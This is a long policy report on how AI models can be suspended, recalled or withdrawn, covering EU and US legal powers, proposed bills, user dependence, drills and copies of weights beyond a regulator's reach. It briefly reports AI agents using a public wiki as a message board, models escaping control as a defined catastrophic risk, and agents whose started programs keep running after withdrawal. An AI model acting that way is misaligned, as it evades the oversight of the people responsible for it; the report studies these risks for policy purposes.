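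Before making a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. The Fable 5 suspension ended similarly, with commitments from Anthropic, but the model was already offline when the talks began. The developer also has a right to be heard, normally with at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this in an emergency. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

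On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Until then it had used the mildest of its new powers, sending requests for information to more than 30 developers in late August. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

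The Commission can remove an American model only from the European market, so the developer could comply by blocking European users while serving everyone else. The Act also does not let the Commission keep a model online if the US government orders the developer to switch it off, which many European politicians said in June that they feared.

### The FRONTIER Act

The United States has nothing comparable. The reviews under President Trump's executive order of June 2026 are voluntary, as Mollenkamp reports, so an agency that finds a danger cannot use them to stop the model. LawAI (2026), a think tank on AI law, wrote that the government was relying on laws written without anything like advanced AI in mind, and without due process for the company. It called this a serious problem and urged Congress to fix it as soon as possible.

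The main bill in Congress is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would give the commerce secretary an emergency power much closer to the FAA's:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
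2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It must describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has the burden of justifying the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
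5. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension as long as Fable 5's could therefore begin and end without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it. During those weeks, the developer's main protection would be the hearing before the secretary's own department.

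The secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or means of access, which would allow several of the milder deployment corrections that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer get round it, presumably including a cloud company that kept the model running. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, which addresses one way a replacement could end up with the same fault. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

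The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help someone make or release a weapon, commit a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". If the law had been in force in June, Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same software flaws would have been central to the hearing.

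The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but has no stated power to lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models below that threshold, the emergency power would not apply to those models.

Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict such a model in any other way on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That appears to rule out another order like the one in June. But Lutnick's stated reason for that order was that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and argue that the limit doesn't apply. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one. The bill expressly allows the developer to bring that case, but does not mention customers such as Legion.

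### The other federal proposals

A separate bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it after a cyber incident involving two OpenAI models. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). An order to stop a model is of little use if the developer can't reliably carry it out, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers seem to assume that it can.

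A draft bill from Anthropic would make a withdrawal considerably harder. Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to go to federal court and prove a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

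*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would ask only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable and lawful. The difference matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Under the no-deference rule, the FAA would have had to persuade a judge in March 2019 without a confirmed cause.

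The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. This omission is a serious flaw when many people depend on the model, because the judge would see evidence of the harm from switching it off but have only a forecast of the harm it might cause.

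Anthropic's experience in June gave it some reason to want a judge involved. Hashim also thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", and has suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive published a broader outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of development. Most of this concerns models that are still in training or that developers use to build the next ones. It might reduce the chance that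 a withdrawal is needed later, but it does little to establish who could order one.

### California and New York

State laws don't clearly provide this authority either. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover advanced models, as transparency laws. Both require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and developers that fail to do so can face a fine. Neither law expressly gives a state agency the power to withdraw a model because it is dangerous.

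A state attorney general might still ask a court to stop a model under older, more general laws. Calvin thinks Anthropic's draft would make this harder because it would prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. How a court would apply those laws to a hosted model is uncertain, and a judge might hesitate to let one state switch off a service used across the country.

The FRONTIER Act would override the state laws' rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. This would remove little power to order a model's withdrawal, because the state laws grant almost none.

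### Who can order what

Only the developer of a hosted model and the government of the developer's home country can cut off users everywhere. Other governments can generally remove the model only from their own territory.

| Who decides | What they can order | Where | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Grounding of an aircraft type | US airlines everywhere; all operators in US territory | At once | Federal appeals court, within 60 days |
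| Other aviation regulators | Ban on an aircraft type | Their own airlines and airspace | At once | Depends on national law |
| The developer | Withdrawal of its own hosted model | Worldwide | Minutes to hours | Customers may sue under their contracts |
| US Commerce Department, under export rules | A licence requirement for foreign access, though its legality is unsettled | Foreign users everywhere, including in the United States | At once | Limited grounds in federal court |
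| European Commission, under the AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | EU market | Normally at least ten working days; sooner if urgent | EU courts |
| California and New York, under their laws on advanced models | No express power to withdraw a model | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| US commerce secretary, under the FRONTIER Act (bill) | Full or partial suspension | Wherever the developer offers the model | On delivery of the order | Hearing within the department; court review only after a final order |
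| Federal court, under Anthropic's draft (not yet introduced) | Block on a model's release or use | Depends on the court's order | After the Commerce Department persuades a judge | Presumably a higher federal court |

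## Whether work that depends on a model can stop

A government with clear legal authority to stop an AI model may still hesitate if stopping it would harm people. The FAA could ground the 737 MAX in an afternoon partly because a cancelled flight rarely endangers anyone. The harm from stopping an AI model depends on what its users are doing with it and how long they can manage without it.

### How long the work can wait

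Some work can be put off. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when eleven frequent users of language models in South Korea were asked to do without them for four consecutive working days. Ten kept to the rules, six of them students. They postponed some tasks until the study was over, gave up others and lowered their standards, as when one decided that her emails to a professor didn't need perfect English.

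The participants had volunteered, and they knew they could use the models again on the fifth day. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never written code without ChatGPT and didn't think she could.

Postponed work also piles up. Suppose people and fallback models together do a fraction f of the usual work during a withdrawal of d days, and can do a fraction h more than usual afterwards. The backlog is (1 − f)d days of work, and clearing it takes (1 − f)d/h days. A company that lost a model for 19 days, as in June 2026, and kept up 80% of its work would fall 3.8 days behind. With 10% extra capacity, it would need another 38 days to catch up.

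Other work can continue more slowly because people or older software can do it. Programming is the best-documented example. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. It estimates that successive AI tools have together increased developers' code changes by 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If developers lost all these tools and returned to their old pace, changes would fall by 64% and releases by 23%. Losing one model would reduce output less, as long as the others could take over.

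That estimate assumes developers can still work without AI, and many no longer want to. From August 2025, the research group METR (2026) paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Between 30 and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that its measurements of AI's effect on speed had become unreliable because they left out the tasks and developers that depended most on AI.

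People who are reluctant to stop using a model may still be able to work without it. The 119 software practitioners surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) mostly described AI as a routine tool that saved them time. They often turned to it before documentation or colleagues, but they kept checking its answers, which suggests that they still understood the work.

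Other work, such as analyzing intelligence during a war, can hardly wait until a replacement model is ready. US forces were using Anthropic's models in operations in Iran when the Pentagon decided in early 2026 to replace them. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month just to begin the switch, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

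A task can change groups. A programmer can put off a new feature for a month, but can't put off repairing a hospital's booking system that failed this morning.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban in 2023

The first large test of losing access to a model came when few people had built much of their work around one. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and Italian users lost access the next day. They got it back on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Other AI tools stayed available, including GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

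Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University, used Italy's ban to measure how ChatGPT affected programmers' output in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France to cancel out anything that affected all three countries. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban. The effect then disappeared. Broader measures of output did not change significantly even in those two days.

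Kreitmeir and Raschky's later work did not support the 50% figure. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced their first paper with an analysis of more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. It found no significant change in overall output between the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. Italians did close fewer issues, which are reported bugs or tasks. The chance of a user closing one on a given day fell by almost a third, from a low average of 1.4%.

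Less experienced users produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave code with faults that beginners could not recognise, though it may simply have distracted them.

Four days may be too short to measure the ban's full effect. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. Their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a study of a few days misses much of the effect because software goes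 through cycles of design, writing, testing and feedback. Perhaps developers also spent the first days finishing work they had started with ChatGPT's help.

Financial analysts slowed down too. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies. An earlier paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reported that Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by about 9%. That figure measures how investors valued the firms and is weak evidence of how much work their staff failed to do.

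Many Italians tried to get round the ban. On its first working day, an index of Google searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose to 52 points above its expected level. The use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9% over the week. VPNs helped because OpenAI was still serving users elsewhere. If it had withdrawn ChatGPT worldwide, VPNs would not have helped, and some of the work that Italians managed to continue in 2023 would have stopped too.

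### What happens during outages

Outages come closer to a worldwide withdrawal, because users can't get around them with a VPN, but they usually end within hours. Researchers have studied their effects mainly on stock trading, where exchanges record every transaction.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. In *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, Lee puts the drop at about 6% over eight major outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, which fits the idea that investors were using ChatGPT to digest it.

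*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines private investors' trading during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in each stock during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Across 2,340 US stocks, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Short-term volatility fell by 9% and trading became slightly cheaper, apparently because investors had been getting similar advice from ChatGPT and acting on it together. An interruption can therefore have benefits that a count of lost output leaves out.

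Neither study had data on which investors used ChatGPT. If some switched to another AI tool, the figures understate how much they depended on AI in general. Cheng told Lee that large institutions use several tools, so fears that one tool's failure would shut down the market were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". That argument would be much weaker if regulators withdrew several models for a shared fault.

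These studies, like those of the Italian ban, describe a period when most people used AI as an occasional helper. There is less evidence from 2026, and the claims are more dramatic. During an outage of Claude on 24 February, users filed more than 4,700 error reports, and the founder of a start-up claimed that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, a figure nobody had measured, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. An outage also can't show how people would react to a withdrawal with no known end, because the sensible response to a two-hour failure is often to wait.

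### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Three days after that outage, the Pentagon, one of Anthropic's most dependent customers, received an order to stop using the company's models altogether. The government blacklisted Anthropic on 27 February because of the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, not because of a fault in the model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its Pentagon work to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). By then Claude was widely embedded in military and national security systems, as Fortune (2026) reported.

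Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that replacing the model on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. The technical part also seems to have been slow. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that in September officials expected to finish moving all classified work off Anthropic's models by October.

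The Pentagon missed Hegseth's deadline by more than a month. Citing a BBC report of 5 October, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) said that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and that the delay arose because Claude was built into several systems. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir, where Claude sorted and analysed intelligence. Two weeks later, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) complained that nobody had explained the delay, so 정's explanation is probably not official. It is still plausible, because each system that contains a model needs its own replacement and tests.

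The courts had surprisingly little influence on the timetable. A judge in California temporarily blocked the blacklisting on 26 March (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the final ruling in August, the judge called the blacklisting "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

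A week after that ruling, Undersecretary Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security tasks. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Axios expected the government to appeal in the California case.

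The phase-out took just over seven months, and Claude stayed in use for most of that time. The Pentagon even used it in a war after calling Anthropic a risk to national security. This was tolerable because officials were worried about what the company might do in future. If Claude had been giving commanders false intelligence, using it for that long would have been indefensible, and the Pentagon would have had to choose between a faulty model and no model.

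### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Pressure from users can undo a model's withdrawal even when they could easily continue their work without it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without a transition period. GPT-5 was better at most tasks, but many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and some described losing a friend. Others had built their workflows around it. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it soon returned. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

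OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. At the end of January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model on 13 February, and it did so despite renewed protests from users. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still have been several hundred thousand people.

By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. Some users most valued the model's readiness to agree with them and comfort them, which was close to the fault that had led OpenAI to roll back an update in April 2025. People who are attached to a model may be the least likely to accept that it is dangerous.

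OpenAI had little reason to resist customers' complaints in August 2025, since it had removed the model to simplify its product. It would presumably have held out longer if it had removed the model because of a serious safety fault. Still, the reversal shows how quickly a company may give in to paying customers when the decision is its own. A regulator's order would make it easier to refuse them.

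### The Philips recall

Medicine has long had to deal with products that are both faulty and necessary. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing devices because their sound-dampening foam could break down, and patients might then inhale particles or harmful gases. Most of the devices treated sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Others were ventilators, which some patients needed to stay alive.

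Philips advised American patients with sleep apnoea to stop using the devices and talk to their doctors, but told ventilator users to talk to a doctor before changing anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, was more cautious about stopping. It recommended that sleep apnoea patients discuss their options with their doctors, including another device, a different treatment, or continuing with the recalled device if the benefits outweighed the risk. It told people who used a ventilator at home not to stop or change their treatment until they had spoken to a doctor. The FDA also suggested that a filter might catch some of the particles, but warned that it could affect how the ventilator worked.

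So the FDA treated the recall as a choice between two risks, in which the right answer depended on the patient. Replacements were scarce, and Philips needed about two years to supply most of them. The company eventually asked patients about their other illnesses and their jobs so that those at greatest risk could get a new device sooner.

A regulator could handle an AI model the same way. It might end general access immediately, give companies a few weeks to move slower work elsewhere, and let a short list of hospitals or power companies keep using the model under close supervision until they had a replacement. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could take this form.

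There are two difficulties. First, neither a regulator nor a developer may know which of a model's customers would be in danger without it, whereas the FDA could rely on doctors who knew their patients. Second, a faulty ventilator mainly harms the person who chooses to keep using it. In one of the scenarios by O'Brien and colleagues, attackers could take control of a model through any customer's account. If that were possible, a hospital that kept the model running would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else.

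### Inventories, fallbacks and exit plans

The missing information has to come from the organisations that use the model. Each would need to list the tasks that depend on it, including those performed by software bought from other companies. For every task, it should record the longest tolerable interruption, the fallback, and who can decide to switch. The Pentagon's experience suggests that uses within purchased software cause the delays. A company that has bought an AI-assisted payroll program, for example, may not know which model the program uses.

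Banks in the European Union already have to do much of this for their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and to identify those that support critical or important functions. For those services, firms must have exit plans that include alternative solutions and a way to move the work and data without disrupting their business. The contracts must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period. These rules would normally cover a hosted model that a bank uses for a critical or important function.

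DORA assumes that the supplier can keep operating during the transition. In June 2026 Anthropic had only hours between the Commerce Department's letter and the shutdown, and no contract with a European bank could have given it more time. An exit plan for an AI model therefore needs a second version for when the model is already unavailable.

European supervisors also oversee the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 they published their first list of companies critical to the financial sector. Its 19 companies include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many banks reach AI models through one of those clouds, so the supervisors may know more about a bank's cloud contract than about its dependence on a particular model.

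Firms must test their continuity plans for critical functions at least once a year. The law is vaguer about exit plans, which firms need only test "sufficiently" and review periodically. A meeting in which managers talk through the plan might be enough, and banks rarely publish the results, so it is hard to know whether any large bank has switched off an AI model in live use to see what happened. Hospitals offer a better precedent, since many practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail.

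### What a drill should measure

A useful drill would switch off the model for real, at least in one department, and without telling most of the staff when. Oh and colleagues' volunteers could plan around their four days, but a real withdrawal would arrive in the middle of the work. Supervisors would need the power to end the drill at once if someone was in danger. They would then record:

1. how long each critical task took to resume, compared with the longest interruption it could tolerate;
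2. how many of the tasks that stopped were missing from the inventory;
3. whether agents left half-finished jobs in a state from which people could safely continue;
4. how many errors people and fallback models made, including those that came to light only weeks later;
5. how large the backlog was and how long it took to clear.

The first result matters most for deciding whether a withdrawal would be safe. If a task can tolerate an hour's interruption and the fallback takes three hours, the organisation has a problem even if its average output hardly falls. The studies of Italy's ban measured averages, so they could have missed serious losses for a few people.

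The length of the drill also matters. Results in the Italian studies differed between four days and four weeks, and an afternoon's drill would mostly show whether people could wait. A company could begin with a day and work up to a week or more for tasks where a mistake would do little harm. Repeating the drill every year would show whether staff were losing the ability to do the work themselves, which a single drill could not. If the same team needed two hours to take over one year and two days the next, the company would learn of the decline while it could still train or hire people.

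## Copies that a withdrawal order would not reach

Drills prepare users to do without a model, but a withdrawal also has to stop the model from running. This is easy with aircraft because every airliner has a registration number, needs a runway and shows up on radar. An airline could hardly have flown a 737 MAX in secret after March 2019. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and the copy works as well as the original in any building with the right chips.

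How far an order reaches therefore depends on who holds the file. These are the main cases, from the easiest to the hardest:

| Where the weights are | Who would have to act | Could outsiders confirm the withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Yes for public access; not for use inside the company |
| Several cloud companies' servers | The developer and each cloud company | Yes for public access, by checking each service |
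| A customer's or government's machines | That customer | Only if the customer allows an inspection |
| A public download page | Everyone who has a copy | No |
| A thief's machines | The thief, or an agency that finds the copy | No, and the developer may not know the copy exists |

### Hosted models

Anyone can check whether a hosted model is still available by sending it a request, as Simon Willison's script did in June 2026. This check doesn't show whether the developer's own staff still use the model. A regulator that wanted the model file destroyed would have to inspect the developer's storage and backups, or trust the developer's statement that it had deleted every copy.

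Cloud companies that host a model also have to cooperate in withdrawing it, and in June they did so quickly. Amazon posted its notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after the government's letter arrived and half an hour before Willison's script failed. Anthropic had asked Amazon to cut off both models "for all users in all regions". Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, says Google's and Microsoft's services also lost access. O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to take particular care where a partner has the weights, and to make sure companies supplying computing power adopt the same shutdown procedures.

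### Weights on a customer's machines

The Pentagon ran Claude on classified networks that Anthropic could not reach. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said in an April 2026 court filing that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model and had no "kill switch" for it. In a filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon had argued the opposite, warning that Anthropic might disable its technology or change the model's behaviour before or during a war.

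Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a legal reason to describe the technology as they did, and both may have been partly right. Anthropic could have altered a new version before delivering it, though the Pentagon could test models first. The phase-out later in 2026 fits Anthropic's account of models already in place, since the Pentagon spent months removing Claude from one system after another.

If Claude had developed a dangerous fault, Anthropic could therefore have warned the Pentagon but not switched off its copies. Outsiders would have had to take the Pentagon's word that the copies were gone, unless it admitted an inspector with a security clearance. Many customers want their own copy because it protects them from a sudden cut-off, but it would also let them keep using a model that had been withdrawn for good reason.

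### Models that anyone can download

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the open-weight model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Microsoft could no longer remove it from the internet. In July 2026, the company took down the pages of its image model Mage-Flow, but converted versions made by other people stayed online, according to 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*.

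Popular models spread much further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which then had more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could return GPT-4o to an earlier version, but it had no reliable way to stop people using or sharing existing copies of gpt-oss-120b. Download counts are a poor measure of how many copies exist, because one user may download the same file many times and the counts on a developer's own page miss copies shared elsewhere.

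The developer can still make the model harder for new users to find by removing its download page, asking sharing sites to delete other people's uploads, and asking cloud companies to stop offering it. It can also publish a repaired version and warn people about the old one. Changing the licence achieves the least. Common licences such as Apache 2.0 grant permission irrevocably, so new terms would bind only people who download later versions, and criminals would ignore them. New filters don't help much either, because anyone running the model can switch them off.

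A warning could work fairly well if the fault harms the user. Airlines did not want to fly an aircraft that might crash, and a hospital whose open-weight model gave dangerous advice would presumably stop using it once warned. But somebody who downloaded a model for its hacking ability has no reason to delete it. Amodei made a related argument in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. In his view, a ban would do nothing about misuse, because the people who misuse models are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

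The need for chips gives governments some leverage. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, needs at least eight machines with eight AI chips each, according to NeuronFeed. Most people who want to use it must therefore go through a company that a government can find. This leverage may not last. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) reports that in October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two desktop computers.

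The only dependable time to stop an open-weight model is before its release. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers first give limited access and watch for unexpected uses, so that they can still change their plans. Amodei wants mandatory tests for both open and closed models. He concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

### Stolen weights

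If a thief keeps quiet, the developer may not know there is a stolen copy to withdraw. The stolen copy would also lack safeguards such as Fable 5's classifiers, because these run separately from the model. Many criminals would be unable to get the chips needed to run a large model, but a foreign intelligence service probably could.

If the thief publishes the file, it spreads like any other open-weight model. Something similar happened in March 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

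In the leaked-model scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, nobody tries to retrieve the file. The company whose filters the leaked model defeated gets a copy, trains its defences against it, and only then restores its own model. That is probably the realistic response to a leak, but it can take time, and every other company at risk from the leaked model has to do the same.

### How far behind open-weight models are

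Withdrawing a hosted model because of a dangerous ability does less good once an open-weight model has the same ability. Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models lag hosted ones by four to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found in April that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The three figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

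If open-weight models' lag in hacking skills stays the same, one should match Fable 5's June level around the end of 2026. A withdrawal as long as the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding would outlast that lag by at least a year.

Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It produced attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

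### Models trained on a withdrawn model's outputs

Other developers may also have used a withdrawn model's answers to train their own models. This method, called distillation, takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Withdrawing the original prevents anyone from collecting new answers, but developers can keep training on answers they have saved, and the models they have already trained keep running. Amodei argues that large-scale distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. His company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but his estimate is close to the gap Epoch AI measured.

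Distillation may not copy every ability equally well. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest leading models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this. If so, a withdrawn model's most dangerous skill might not pass fully to models distilled from it. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the testers' requests for help with attacks, so anyone could use whatever skill it had.

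The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, but someone would have to prove the connection, and the training data may be secret and held abroad. Descendants of open-weight models are also hard to trace, because people in different countries repeatedly modify them and pass them on. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight models that users have retrained to disable their safeguards. Even if the connection is proven, only testing can show whether a descendant has the original fault.

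### Agents cut off partway through a task

Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily stop work it has already started. Fable 5 could work on a task for days without a person and delegate parts of it to other agents, according to AI Radar, a digest of Amazon's cloud announcements. If the model is withdrawn, programs it has started and any agents that use other models may keep running.

When Anthropic shut down Fable 5, sessions in progress failed with errors and new requests went to a weaker model, according to The State of AI. Willison's script received only an error, so evidently not every service redirected requests. There seems to be no public figure for how many jobs were interrupted or how much damage this caused.

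Developers could give AI agents something like the rule that let aircraft in flight land. An agent's software would record each finished step and make its changes to a copy of the files, replacing the originals only when the whole job was done. When notified of a withdrawal, the software would stop any programs and other agents it had started. A person or a fallback model could then continue from the record.

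How long the suspect model should keep working depends on the fault. If it has begun to write slightly worse code, giving it an extra hour to finish is probably harmless. If it is breaking into other companies' systems, it should stop at once, even if that leaves its user's files in disorder.

### The move to open-weight models after June 2026

Many commentators responded to the Fable 5 suspension by recommending open-weight models as a backup. Digital Applied's *Do Not Single-Source Your AI* (2026) argued that no government directive can switch off weights that a company has downloaded and runs itself. Digital Applied sells help with such arrangements. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were talking about open models, and that wanting a fallback was especially common in Europe. Neither source measured how many companies switched.

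The best public figures come from Vercel, a cloud company whose AI Gateway forwards developers' requests to models from many companies. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July.

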